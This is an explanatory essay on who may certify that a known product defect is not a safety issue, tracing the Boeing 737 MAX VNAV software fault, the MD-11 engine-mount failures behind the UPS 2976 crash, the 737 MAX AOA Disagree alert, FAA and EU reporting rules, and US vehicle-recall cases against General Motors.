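# Who may certify that a discovered defect is not a safety issue in regulated industries

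## What is decided when a defect is called "not a safety issue"?

Manufacturers often find defects in products that customers are already using. A defect is any departure from a product's intended design, manufacture or performance, whether or not it is dangerous. The laws on aircraft, cars, nuclear plants, medical devices and consumer goods each define, in different words, how dangerous a defect must be to count as safety-related. A negative determination is a decision that a known defect does not meet that threshold. This decision usually settles whether regulators, customers and the public hear about the defect, and the manufacturer is usually the first to make it because it holds the data. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face similar decisions about flaws in models they have already released.

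### The 737 MAX flight-computer fault

One negative determination, about a software fault in the Boeing 737 MAX, became public in September 2026. The aircraft's flight management computer stores the crew's programmed route, and its vertical navigation function, VNAV, keeps the aircraft at the planned altitude at each waypoint. The fault appears after a go-around, in which the crew breaks off a landing, climbs away and lines up for another attempt. According to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*, it requires a precision approach with the autopilot engaged, a missed approach, and a change by the pilot to the programmed flight plan. The Iranian news site Tabnak, in *وقتی یک خط کد، بوئینگ را دوباره به دردسر انداخت* (2026), describes the trigger more narrowly: the crew sends the aircraft directly to a waypoint that belongs neither to the approach nor to its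 transition segment. VNAV then disengages, and the aircraft reverts to a simpler form of automatic pitch control. GE Aerospace supplies the software, and the fault is in versions 14 and 14.1, which the industry calls U14.

Pilots of the Canadian airline WestJet found the defect in 2024, on a validation flight before the aircraft entered service. WestJet was the first airline to report it to Boeing and sent supporting data, according to an internal memo described in Reuters' *Selon une note de service, WestJet a été la première à signaler*. CBS News dates the first report to November 2024. Boeing reviewed it and concluded in February 2025 that the defect was not a safety issue. Boeing did not tell its other customers for nearly two years after WestJet's report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet*, which relays the trade site Simple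 Flying.

In 2026 Boeing received more information from operators and convened a formal safety review board. In late August it sent all 737 operators a bulletin saying that the fault was not an immediate safety issue, that updated guidance for pilots would come in November, and that the software fix would come sometime in 2028. Boeing has since said it is trying to bring both forward. Also in August, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certified the smallest MAX variant, the MAX 7, with the affected software on board. Boeing sent the review board's findings to the FAA in September. The public learned of the fault on 26 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported it from company documents (CNA, *Boeing flags 737 MAX software glitch affecting landing navigation feature, WSJ reports*).

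The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, then held back certification of the largest variant, the MAX 10, until the agency had ruled on the fault. Its Corrective Action Review Board, a panel convened to judge such problems, met on 2 October and found no safety concern. According to *FAA panel finds Boeing 737 Max software glitch poses no safety risk* (Versprille, 2026), the agency's reason was that "pilots retain full control of the aircraft" and that the indications to the crew are "clear and unambiguous". The FAA issued an advisory bulletin a day later. Tabnak reports that the bulletin also covers older 737s, from the 737-600 to the 737-900ER, if they carry the same software, and that the agency saw no grounds for a mandatory directive. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October. AVweb noted that the software finding had allowed the process to continue.

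Some customers still did not want the software. United Airlines said in September that it was not taking new aircraft with U14 installed, and Southwest asked for an earlier version. Boeing went back to older software on new aircraft to keep deliveries going (Aviation Week, *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing*). That works for the MAX 8 and MAX 9, which can run either version, but the MAX 7 and MAX 10 currently run only on U14. United is the largest buyer of the MAX 10, with 167 firm orders.

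### Three decisions behind one phrase

In the 737 case, "not a safety issue" covered an engineering finding, a legal classification and a decision about disclosure, and different people could have made each one.

An engineering finding is a technical conclusion about what fails, how often and with what consequences. Boeing made the finding, starting from WestJet's data, and its review board examined the matter again in 2026 before the FAA looked at the result. Published accounts differ on parts of the finding that can be checked. According to The Jerusalem Post, Simple Flying wrote that the aircraft could leave its flight path and force pilots to take manual control suddenly. Boeing told CBS News that the autopilot keeps working and that all pilots are trained to land without VNAV. The FAA's reasoning fits Boeing's description better, and a simulator session could settle the point. The burden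 on the crew, a concern one airline source raised with CBS News, is harder to measure because the fault occurs close to the ground, when pilots are already busy.

Legal classification means deciding whether an engineering finding fits the words of a statute or rule. For aircraft, the FAA's term is "unsafe condition", and its other decisions on flight software give some idea of what the term covers. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Rockwell Collins, Inc. Flight Management Systems* (2020) followed reports that flight-management software was issuing incorrect turn commands when crews edited one altitude field or switched on temperature compensation. MCAS, the 737 MAX flight-control function behind the crashes of 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people, could push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA called this an unsafe condition that could end in "impact with terrain" and ordered a correction.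 In November 2026, the agency ordered repeated tests on about 300 older 737s, according to UA.News' *FAA mandates inspections of certain Boeing 737 Next Generation aircraft* (2026). On these aircraft, missing or wrong data on the position of the spoilers (panels on the wing) can stop a monitor from detecting that the two engines are producing very different thrust. The aircraft may then roll, and the crew may lose control if they do not catch it in time.

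In these three cases the equipment either gives a wrong command or fails without any indication. The VNAV fault removes a convenience, and the crew can see that it is gone. This difference probably explains why the FAA based its stated reason on control and clear indications, though four cases are weak evidence for a rule. The stated reason does not mention extra workload. Two people could agree on every technical fact about the go-around, including how much it adds to the pilots' workload, and still disagree about whether it is an unsafe condition. A company's lawyers and engineers may also judge this differently. Boeing made a provisional judgment in February 2025, and the FAA made the authoritative one in October 2026.

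The wording also changed during the case. Boeing concluded in February 2025 that the defect was "not a safety issue", but in its August 2026 bulletin it described the defect as not an *immediate* safety issue. Bloomberg (2026) quoted the FAA as saying "not a safety concern", while Tabnak gave the agency's conclusion as no *unacceptable* risk, a weaker claim than no risk. A negative determination places a defect's risk below a threshold, which can be well above zero.

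Whether to disclose a defect is another separate decision. A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to tell a regulator, customers or the public about a defect within a set time. The duty commonly doesn't apply if the defect is classified as below the threshold, but a company can still tell customers about a defect it considers harmless. Boeing did so in August 2026, in a bulletin that played down the fault but described it to every operator. In October, the FAA ruled out a safety concern but still sent an advisory notice to US carriers and foreign regulators. For the first 21 months, Boeing alone decided whether to disclose the defect. The February 2025 classification seems to have settled that decision too, without anyone separately asking whether other airlines would want to know.

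### Was Boeing right?

The regulator agreed with Boeing's assessment of the fault. The fault needs an uncommon sequence of events, crews have procedures for flying without VNAV, and neither CBS News nor Versprille reports an accident or injury from it. There is also a practical case against sending every airline an urgent notice about every anomaly, because the notices that matter would be easier to miss. The VNAV fault is one of many bugs in U14, according to Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions*. On this reading, the system worked because the company screened out a minor fault, looked again when new reports arrived, and passed the result to the regulator, which confirmed it.

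The other reading is that the decision left operators without useful information. From November 2024 to August 2026, an airline flying U14 could encounter the fault in service without having heard of it, although WestJet and Boeing both knew. The FAA's response suggests that the information was worth having. An FAA official said that Boeing would issue a bulletin on how to respond when the malfunction occurs, and Boeing is working with airlines on a procedure for switching VNAV back on. If those instructions help crews in late 2026, they would have helped in 2025 too. Wider notice might also have brought in reports sooner, since pilots who know about a fault are more likely to recognise it and write it up. That is an inference, but it matters here because further information from operators led Boeing to look at the fault again.

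The FAA's later agreement with Boeing shows that Boeing's first conclusion was correct, or at least that the FAA shares it, but it also does not show that Boeing's first review was careful. The FAA ruled on the findings of a formal board, after the additional operator information had come in. Boeing reached its first conclusion before either existed. A company that cleared defects on little evidence would still often be right, because many defects are minor.

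The FAA certified the MAX 7 with the affected software in August 2026 and received the board's findings in September. CBS News and Versprille do not say whether the agency's certification staff already knew about the fault in August. Once it was disclosed, Bedford thought it serious enough to stop the MAX 10 until his agency had ruled. If the staff did not know in August, Boeing's negative determination had kept from the FAA a fact it would have wanted before certifying the MAX 7. Given its ruling weeks later, the FAA would presumably still have certified the plane, but it would have judged the fault for itself first.

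The airlines' refusals are weaker evidence against Boeing than they seem. Ostrower reports that US airlines had avoided U14 for years because of other glitches and stayed with a version nearly a decade old. Alaska, American, Southwest and United all told CBS News that none of their in-service MAX aircraft used it. The August bulletin therefore gave them one more reason to avoid it. The operators flying U14 most needed the information, but it was not clear how many there were when the story broke. The refusals do show that a customer can apply a stricter test than the regulator. The Daily Chronicle's *Boeing’s 737 MAX software issue not a safety risk, but concerns linger* (2026), a reprint from the Seattle Times, reported that people in the industry were still worried about pilot workload two weeks after the FAA's ruling. An airline with that worry can decline an aircraft, but only if someone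 has told it about the fault.

### A certificate that nobody issues

A decision that a defect is harmless often produces no certificate. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it publishes a directive with a number, a docket, a description of the fault and a list of the aircraft concerned, and anyone can read it and object. A company that finds no safety issue usually just closes an entry in an internal file and sends no report. Boeing's determination of February 2025 became public 19 months later, and only because a newspaper had obtained company documents. The FAA's statement of 2 October is an unusual example of a negative determination published with a reason.

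This makes such decisions very hard to judge from outside. Suppose a manufacturer reviews 100 defects, reports 10 and clears 90. The regulator can examine the 10 and count the false alarms. If 5 of the 90 were dangerous, no outsider can find out until one of them injures somebody, an employee talks, or a court orders the company to hand over its files. The less often a dangerous defect leads to an accident, the longer the mistake stays hidden. A company with poor judgement and some luck can therefore have as clean a public record, for some years, as a company with good judgement.

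### Who can hold the authority

Sign-off authority is the recognised power to make a determination that others may act on. In the 737 case, Boeing held it first and the FAA second. CBS News attributes the February 2025 determination to the company as a whole, so outsiders cannot tell which person or committee made it, or what they had to lose by being wrong.

Some laws instead name a responsible officer, a senior person who is personally answerable for reporting a defect. A regulator may also delegate some of its approval powers to a company or its employees. An outside assessor may review a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The assessor or the developer may then sign a safety attestation, a statement that the system meets a stated safety condition. The table shows in general terms what each possible decision-maker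 tends to know and how a wrong or unwelcome decision could harm them.

| Decision-maker | What they know | What they stand to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | How the part or program fails, and what the tests showed; often not the fleet-wide picture or the legal threshold | Standing with the employer after an unwelcome finding; a professional licence, where one exists |
| Internal board | Engineering results, field reports, and the cost of a fix or a delay | Company money and delivery dates; little individually, since members share the blame |
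| Responsible officer | What staff pass upwards | Personal penalties, position and reputation |
| Delegate | The company's technical data and the regulator's criteria | The delegated power on one side, the employer's goodwill on the other |
| Regulator | What the company submits, plus reports from other firms and users | Public trust after a missed danger; political support after a costly delay |
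| Court | Documents and testimony that the parties bring out, usually years later and often after an injury | Very little beyond reversal on appeal |
| Outside assessor | Whatever access the contract or the law provides | Reputation and liability; future work, if the company under review pays the fee |

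## Who decides in aviation, and what does the regulator see?

In US aviation, the manufacturer is the first to decide whether a defect must be reported to the regulator. The FAA's reporting rule (14 CFR 21.3) applies to the holder of a type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart A—General* (2017) requires the holder to report any failure, malfunction or defect that "it determines" has resulted in one of 13 listed occurrences. The holder must also report a defect in a product that has left the factory if it determines that the defect could result in one of these occurrences.

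The list includes engine failures, fires caused by faulty equipment, the complete loss of more than one hydraulic or electrical power system, and a "significant aircraft primary structural defect or failure" caused by fatigue, corrosion or lack of strength. Most entries apply regardless of how dangerous the event was. An engine failure is on the list even if the aircraft lands safely with nobody hurt. This takes some discretion away from the company, but no list can cover every fault. The flight-computer problem on the 737 MAX, for example, doesn't obviously match any of the 13 entries. The holder also need not report a failure that has already happened if it determines that improper maintenance or use was the cause, or that someone else has told the FAA.

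The holder has 24 hours to report after it "has determined" that a reportable failure occurred. Section 21.3 sets no time limit for reaching that determination, so a company could investigate for a year and still meet the deadline as written if it reported within 24 hours of its determination. FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements*, a guidance page for manufacturers, treats investigating an event and deciding whether to report it as separate steps, and the company performs both.

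### Boeing's board and the FAA's board

In 2005, Boeing signed an agreement with the FAA that set up a formal continued operational safety programme for handling problems in aircraft already in service. Boeing sends the events it places in the programme to its internal safety review board and reports them to the FAA. According to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), Brian Knaup, who manages the relevant FAA branch, testified that Boeing submits about 4,000 reports a year. About half are potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 of those lead to airworthiness directives, the FAA's legally binding orders to inspect or repair.

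Directives therefore follow 1.25 to 2.5% of all reports, or 2.5 to 5% of the potential safety issues. Reports that don't lead to a directive can still describe real hazards, because one directive can deal with several reports, an older directive may already cover the hazard, and airlines often fix things without an order. At 4,000 reports a year, or about 16 every working day, the FAA can't plausibly rebuild each analysis from raw data, so it has to rely heavily on how Boeing describes the event.

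The FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023), the internal order that governs this work, starts with a senior engineer or a group of engineers triaging each event. An urgent unsafe condition goes straight to an emergency review, and a potential hazard goes to an engineer for risk analysis. If the risk looks negligible, staff record that conclusion and keep the event on file to help spot trends, but they don't pursue it further unless new information arrives.

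For the hazards that remain, the engineer calculates the risk to the whole fleet if nobody does anything:

fleet risk = average probability per flight × average severity × flights remaining

The engineer also calculates the risk per flight, because a small fleet can have a low expected number of accidents even when each flight is dangerous. As an invented example, suppose a fault causes a fatal accident once in 100 million flights, and the fleet has 10 million flights left. The expected number of fatal accidents is 0.1. For an ageing type with 50,000 flights left and a fault that causes a fatal accident once in a million flights, the expected number is only 0.05, yet each flight is 100 times more dangerous. The FAA does these calculations for large passenger and cargo aircraft with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM).

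If the result exceeds two-thirds of the FAA's risk guideline for that type of product, the case must go to the Corrective Action Review Board, the panel that considered the VNAV fault. An FAA branch manager and a technical adviser chair it. The engineer who handled the case presents it to at least three other engineers and to specialists in flight testing, production and operations. A risk expert who did not do the analysis must check it before the presentation. The board seeks consensus, and the branch manager decides if it can't reach one. If the calculated risk is above the guideline and the board decides to do nothing, the branch manager must sign a memo accepting the risk, which comes close to a negative determination signed by a named official. For risks below two-thirds of the guideline, the order requires only a recorded rationale.

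Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues a directive when it finds that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The second condition excludes one-off damage. Part 39, which contains this test, sets no numerical threshold for an "unsafe condition", so in practice the decision depends heavily on the risk guidelines. Under a draft FAA policy statement from 2025, however, calculated risk is one factor among several.

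This procedure has two weak points. First, some FAA branches have agreements under which the manufacturer does the risk analysis on the FAA's behalf, and the order lets each branch decide how deeply to review the result. Second, the formula multiplies its inputs, so a single mistaken judgement that a failure can't lead to a crash brings the result close to zero, however many flights remain. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that FAA guidance did not say how decision-makers should treat uncertainty in these results. The revised order now recommends testing how much the result changes when the inputs are very uncertain, especially for severe hazards, but an engineer who is confidently wrong about the inputs would still have no reason to run that test.

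### The MD-11 engine mount

That kind of mistake preceded the crash of UPS Flight 2976. On 4 November 2025, the left engine of an MD-11 freighter tore off the wing during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft climbed about 30 feet and came down in an industrial area. Three pilots and 12 people on the ground died, according to *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976* (Homendy, 2026). Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates accidents. Boeing became responsible for the MD-11 when it bought the aircraft's designer, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997.

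Each wing engine hangs from a pylon that meets the wing at two points. At the rear point, two metal lugs side by side hold a spherical bearing, and a bolt through the bearing joins them to the wing. The bearing's outer ring, called the race, has a grease groove on the inside. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes fatigue cracks that started around the whole edge of this groove and spread through the race until it split in two. A split race changes how the lugs share the load. On Flight 2976, both lugs had cracked and then broke.

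Boeing had first learned of such a failure 23 years earlier, in 2002, when an airline reported a bearing race that had broken in half and a forward lug that had bent, leaving a 0.032-inch gap between the tops of the two lugs. Boeing recommended replacing the bearing immediately and the bulkhead, which includes the lugs, at the next heavy maintenance visit. Investigators found no evidence that Boeing put the event through a continued operational safety review. Boeing's analysis from that year is missing, so the reason probably can't be determined.

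In September 2007 a maintenance firm found another broken race, this time with a crack in the lug. The aircraft had made only 6,058 flights. Boeing judged the crack too large to smooth away and recommended replacing the whole bulkhead. The 2005 agreement was in force by then, and Boeing did send this event to its safety review board. The board concluded that the problem was "not a safety issue", reasoning that a broken bearing would not make the lugs give way. Boeing reported that conclusion to the FAA.

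According to Aviation Week, Boeing gave three reasons: its analysis showed "practically no growth" in a lug crack, one lug would hold if the other failed, and mechanics would notice any damage because they looked at the assembly every 30 months. The first reason is hard to reconcile with a crack that had already grown too large to repair. The second assumes the lugs are independent backups, but both take their load through the same bearing, which can damage both if it breaks. The third depended on airlines looking that often. UPS's programme had general and detailed visual inspections of the mount every 72 months, as AVweb reported from the hearing, and the accident aircraft last had them in 2021.

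The lug crack never reached the safety process. Melanie Violette, an FAA technical adviser, testified that if it had, "the determination might very well have been different". Boeing's repair staff knew about the crack and were recommending a new bulkhead because of it, but the review that classified the event was done without that information. The FAA received Boeing's conclusion and its reasoning, but was not told about the crack, the fact that most directly contradicted that reasoning.

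Lawyers for the victims' families give a harsher account. In a press release quoted in STAT Times' *NTSB hearing reveals prior warnings before fatal UPS MD-11 crash* (2026), their firm claims that the 2007 board did recognise that a bearing failure could damage a lug, and that management kept the "not a safety issue" finding anyway. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a board could accept that one lug might be damaged and still believe that the joint as a whole would hold. But it matters a great deal whether the board was unaware of the risk to the lug or managers discounted it, and the law firm is not a neutral source on that question because it has claims in court.

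Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, told the Associated Press that a 1980 McDonnell Douglas bulletin had called failures of this bearing race a "safety of flight condition" (reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A part that broke on a UPS plane that crashed in Kentucky* (2026)). The bulletin followed the 1979 crash of an American Airlines DC-10, the MD-11's predecessor, which also lost its left engine on take-off. Investigators blamed that crash on damage done during maintenance, so it did not prove the bearing dangerous. Even so, someone should have asked why Boeing rated the same kind of failure lower than the original designer had.

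### What Boeing told the airlines

Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and wrote to operators in May 2008. It chose a service letter, which is normally for information, over a service bulletin, which signals a notable or potentially critical safety issue. In the letter, Boeing recommended the new bearing, mentioned one incident but not the cracked lug, and said existing inspections "are sufficient" to detect a complete failure of the race.

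Three more reports arrived within nine months. One concerned a UPS aircraft, and Boeing added it to the 2007 case instead of opening a new one. Another described lugs that had deformed enough to leave a 0.027-inch gap, though a test found no crack. In February 2011, Boeing revised its letter to describe four race failures on three aircraft, and stated that the failures would not result in a safety of flight condition. Boeing again did not mention damage to the lugs, and still allowed airlines to replace a worn bearing with one of the old design.

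UPS read both letters. Insurance Journal reports that the airline revised its maintenance manual after the first and decided that the second required no further action. But a mechanic at ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, the contractor that maintained UPS's MD-11s, told investigators that he had never heard of the 2011 letter.

In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to postpone the first advanced structural inspection of 104 MD-11 components, including these lugs, from 19,900 flights to 29,260. The FAA, which relies heavily on the applicant's own analysis in such requests, agreed. The aircraft with the cracked lug in 2007 had made about a fifth as many flights as the new limit allowed. The Inquirer reports that the accident aircraft was roughly 7,000 flights short of its next detailed inspection. If that is the postponed inspection, the aircraft had made about 22,000 flights and was already past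 the original limit. Homendy said the FAA should have done more to challenge the request, according to Newsday.

The NTSB counted ten earlier bearing failures, from 2002 to 2022. Airlines and repair firms told Boeing about seven and the FAA about four. Only two were reported to both, and one was reported to neither. Boeing's formal process produced a single case, covering two events. The FAA says that under today's process each event would have its own case, which could prompt the FAA to do its own review. After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s and found broken bearing races on three.

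### Who was responsible for the missed warning?

Boeing and the FAA acknowledged at the hearing in May 2026 that they had misunderstood the risk. Scott Hirsch, a senior director at Boeing, said he could not explain how his predecessors had decided which events to report, and that all the events would be reportable by today's standards. Boeing now classes the bearing as a principal structural element, a part whose failure could destroy the aircraft. During the MD-11's original certification, the pylon's supplier gave that status to the lugs but not to the bearing.

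In a submission to the NTSB, quoted in ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026), UPS said it saw no need for extra inspections because Boeing had told it that the problem did not affect safety of flight. UPS added that Boeing put the better inspection procedure into the maintenance manual but never into the FAA-approved schedule that would have made it compulsory. The contractor says UPS asked its mechanics to check only for corrosion.

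UPS's main argument, that it was reasonable to trust Boeing's classification, is strong. An airline sees a few aircraft while the manufacturer hears from the whole fleet, and Boeing's classification came without the fact a UPS engineer would most have wanted. UPS's case is weaker on inspections, because one of the early failures was on a UPS aircraft and both letters described what a broken race looks like. An airline could have told its mechanics to look for one without disputing Boeing's view of the danger, though the bearing sits deep in the mount and is hard to examine with the engine in place. Guzzetti thinks Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the contractor share responsibility. This account is based on sworn testimony and the parties' submissions, because the NTSB didn't expect to publish its final report, with an official probable cause, until late 2026 or early 2027.

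Boeing reported the 2007 event to its board and the FAA and wrote to the airlines about it, but it gave each of them a conclusion without the evidence they would have needed to question it.

### The missing alert on the 737 MAX

For more than a year, Boeing told neither the FAA nor its customers that a cockpit alert did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft. The alert, called "AOA Disagree", is meant to warn pilots when the readings from the plane's two angle-of-attack vanes differ. The vanes measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing's engineers discovered in 2017, months after deliveries began, that the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had also paid for an optional angle-of-attack gauge. The House of Representatives' transportation committee said in its final report on the 737 MAX (September 2020) that the alert did not work on about 80% of the fleet.

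Boeing said in a May 2019 public statement that a company review had found the missing alert did not adversely affect safety or operation, so Boeing left the correction for the next planned update of the display software. The House committee reported that this update was due in 2020. Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the fault and told the FAA only after the October 2018 crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX, in which one faulty vane had triggered MCAS. In December 2018, Boeing's safety review board reconsidered the missing alert and reached the same conclusion.

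The FAA largely agreed. Its review board rated the problem "low risk", though the agency also said that earlier notice to airlines would have reduced possible confusion. The final report by Indonesia's accident investigators (2019), however, listed the alert's absence among the factors that contributed to the crash, because the crew could not record the alert and mechanics therefore lost a clue that the vane was faulty. Boeing had treated the alert as extra information for pilots in flight, and seems to have given little weight to its use to mechanics afterwards.

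A defect can be harmless and still mean that the product doesn't match its certificate. The FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, told the House committee in 2019 that safety regulations did not require the alert. But Boeing had included it in the design that the FAA approved, so every aircraft had to have it in working order. Boeing reviewed whether the defect was dangerous, then acted as though the answer also settled whether the aircraft matched their certificate.

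### Approving designs and judging defects

Delegation, which people often blame in these cases, mainly concerns aircraft that nobody has bought yet. Federal law lets the FAA hand some of its certification work to qualified private persons. At Boeing, the FAA has authorised a unit of company employees to check designs against the regulations and grant some approvals on its behalf. The FAA can supervise the unit, decide which findings to keep for itself, and withdraw the authority.

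When Boeing decides that a defect in a delivered aircraft is not a safety issue, it acts in its own name as the certificate holder. Its authority comes from the words "it determines" in section 21.3. Employees don't need the FAA's permission to make the decision, and the FAA has no appointment to withdraw if they make it badly. The line between the company's own decisions and work done for the FAA is less clear where an FAA branch lets the manufacturer perform risk analysis on the agency's behalf. The MD-11 inspection limits are also an in-between case, because the FAA made that decision itself but based it on Boeing's analysis. Tighter control of delegates would probably not have changed the 2007 finding.

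Much of the reform after the two MAX crashes nevertheless dealt with delegates. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the people whom a manufacturer of large aircraft selects for its delegated unit, and it penalises supervisors who interfere with their work. Other parts of the Act concern defects. Holders of type certificates for large aircraft must give the FAA safety-critical information, including new findings that would materially change what they submitted earlier. Section 130, which the FAA's order reproduces, requires the agency to tell Congress the results of its risk analysis after a fatal accident if a directive is likely to follow.

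The act also required the FAA to mandate safety management systems, which are formal company processes for finding hazards, assessing their risk and checking that the remedies work. A 2015 settlement with the FAA had already required Boeing to adopt one, according to a statement from Senator Cantwell's office (2024). The FAA's rule of April 2024 extended the requirement to companies that both design and build aircraft, and gave existing manufacturers until May 2027 to comply.

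Under one provision of that rule, 14 CFR 5.57, a firm that identifies a hazard in the operating environment must notify any other firm that contributes to the safety of its products and that, as far as it knows, could address the hazard or reduce the risk. An airline that maintains the manufacturer's aircraft seems to qualify. The provision could have required Boeing to tell every MD-11 operator about the bent and cracked lugs, but only if Boeing had first identified the damage as a hazard. The rule defines a hazard as a condition that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an accident, and Boeing's board had concluded in 2007 that the damage could not do so.

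In the European Union, point 21.A.3A of the certification rules requires the holder of a design approval to report any failure, malfunction, defect or other occurrence that it is aware of and that has resulted, or may result, in an unsafe condition. The holder must report within 72 hours of identifying the possible unsafe condition. It must also run a system for collecting and analysing reports to spot harmful trends.

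The word "possible" should lead companies to report earlier, because they can identify a possible danger well before they finish an investigation. The American text is stricter in one respect, because it makes a significant fatigue failure in primary structure reportable whether or not anyone thinks it dangerous. The European test depends on a judgement about safety, so a European manufacturer that was sure the second lug would hold could have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to report.

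## May a carmaker decide for itself that a known defect is harmless?

American carmakers, like aircraft manufacturers, are the first to decide whether a defect in their products is dangerous. The regulator can overrule them, but if a company resists, the regulator has to prove its case in court. General Motors (GM) resisted repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s, and the resulting judgments set most of the limits on a carmaker's discretion.

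### When the duty to notify begins

Section 30118(c) of the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* requires a manufacturer that knows of a defect to notify the Secretary of Transportation and the vehicle's owners, purchasers and dealers if it "decides in good faith" that the problem affects motor vehicle safety. Read literally, the section doesn't require notice from a company that knows everything about a defect but sincerely considers it harmless, or from one that never decides whether the defect is related to safety.

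The definitions leave much to interpretation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which exercises the Secretary's powers over vehicle safety, reprints them in *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2013). The definition of "defect" is circular, since it includes any defect in performance, construction, a component or material. "Motor vehicle safety" means that a vehicle performs without exposing people to an "unreasonable risk of accidents" or, if a crash does happen, to an unreasonable chance of being killed or hurt. NHTSA's booklet for car owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls*, lists wheels that crack, accelerators that stick and wipers that don't work properly as examples of safety-related defects, and faulty radios, poor paint and excessive oil consumption as examples of defects that are not safety-related.

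The U.S. Code requires notice within a "reasonable time" after the manufacturer first decides that a safety-related defect exists. NHTSA's regulation, 49 CFR 573.6, gives the company five working days from that decision to report to the agency. As with the 24-hour rule for aircraft, a slow investigation doesn't by itself break the deadline. But the car rule makes delay easier to see afterwards, because the report must include a dated chronology of the events that led to the decision. NHTSA can then ask why the decision took so long. It asked GM this about a faulty ignition switch, and GM later admitted in NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) that it had violated the law.

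NHTSA can also decide for itself whether a defect is safety-related. It publishes an initial decision, hears from the manufacturer and any other interested person, and then makes a final decision. If it finds a safety-related defect, it must order the company to notify owners and fix the vehicles. Few cases get that far. The NHTSA booklet says that manufacturers start most recalls before the agency is involved, and that when agency investigators want a recall, they present the case to an internal panel and then send the company a letter requesting one. A company that still refuses can challenge the final order in federal court, where the agency bears the burden of proof. The FAA has more power, since its airworthiness directives bind operators without a trial.

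### Overloaded trucks and broken wheels

The first of these disputes to reach an appeals court was *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (D.C. Circuit, 1975), usually known as *Wheels*. GM had fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks, built for the 1960 to 1965 model years, with an optional three-piece wheel that sometimes broke. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported an accident to the government in 1968, and GM said it knew of 53 failures. GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks, often with heavy camper bodies, but government investigators found that 96% of the known failures had happened under loads below the wheel's design strength.

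GM's engineers had therefore made a negative determination. In May 1969 the company wrote to 280,000 owners warning them about overloading, without acknowledging any defect. That October it offered to replace the wheels on about 50,000 trucks that carried campers or other special bodies, "as a matter of customer relations". The government accepted the offer but reserved the right to go further, and in November 1970 it ordered GM to send defect notices to the remaining owners, which GM refused to do.

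When a trial judge ruled in 1974, the government had sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures. A statistician estimated that it could have documented 1,503. The judge held that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever had caused them. GM argued on appeal that only failures in trucks used within its specifications should count.

The D.C. Circuit rejected both positions. Under its test, a vehicle or part is defective if a significant number of examples fail during normal operation, which includes misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as moderate overloading. The test excludes parts that wear out with age. The government doesn't have to explain the failures. If the part should last as long as the vehicle, a significant number of failures is enough to make the government's initial case, and the manufacturer must then show that the owners' abuse was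 gross and unforeseeable.

Later courts read "significant" as anything more than trivial. An estimated 1,503 of the 810,000 wheels GM had installed failed, or about 0.2%. The court still sent the case back for trial, because some of the government's witnesses had loaded their trucks far beyond the rated weight. GM's overloading defence had an obvious weakness, because a plate on each truck gave a maximum of 7,500 pounds when the real limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700.

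*Wheels* considerably reduced manufacturers' discretion. A wheel can be legally defective even if an engineer is right that it meets its specification and that owners are misusing it. The court also held that GM's two letters did not count as defect notices, partly because they implied that nothing was wrong with the wheel. By then NHTSA prohibited defect notices from stating or implying that the problem was not a defect. Boeing's letters to MD-11 operators, which recommended a new bearing but played down the danger of the old one, would have had trouble meeting that standard.

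### The Cadillac steering arm

A defect also has to create an unreasonable risk. GM disputed that its defect did so in the D.C. Circuit case *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Pitman Arms*. The pitman arm helps transmit the steering wheel's movement to the front wheels. In 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs it could break from metal fatigue, leaving the driver unable to steer. GM had sold about six times as many replacement arms for these cars as for those of adjacent model years, and it no longer disputed that the part was defective.

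GM argued instead that the arms broke only under high stress, mainly during parking and other slow manoeuvres, when losing the steering was not dangerous. Its expert, Alan Tetelman, predicted that the roughly 40,000 surviving cars would cause two injuries over the rest of their service lives, one of them incapacitating, and put the chance of even one death below 1%. The trial judge accepted this analysis and ruled for GM.

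The government had shown how a failure at low speed could still cause a crash. In a test with an arm that could be separated on command, a car turning a corner at 5 mph entered the opposing lane 1.125 seconds after the arm separated. Another expert testified that in a U-turn at the same speed, the median driver would take more than 1.6 seconds to start braking.

The appeals court reversed in a short opinion. GM had sold far more replacement arms than normal, arms had failed while people were driving, and a failure left the driver without control. The majority held that these undisputed facts showed an unreasonable risk of accidents, and it did not discuss Tetelman's estimate. Later in 1977 the D.C. Circuit took a similar approach to a GM carburettor defect that could cause engine fires.

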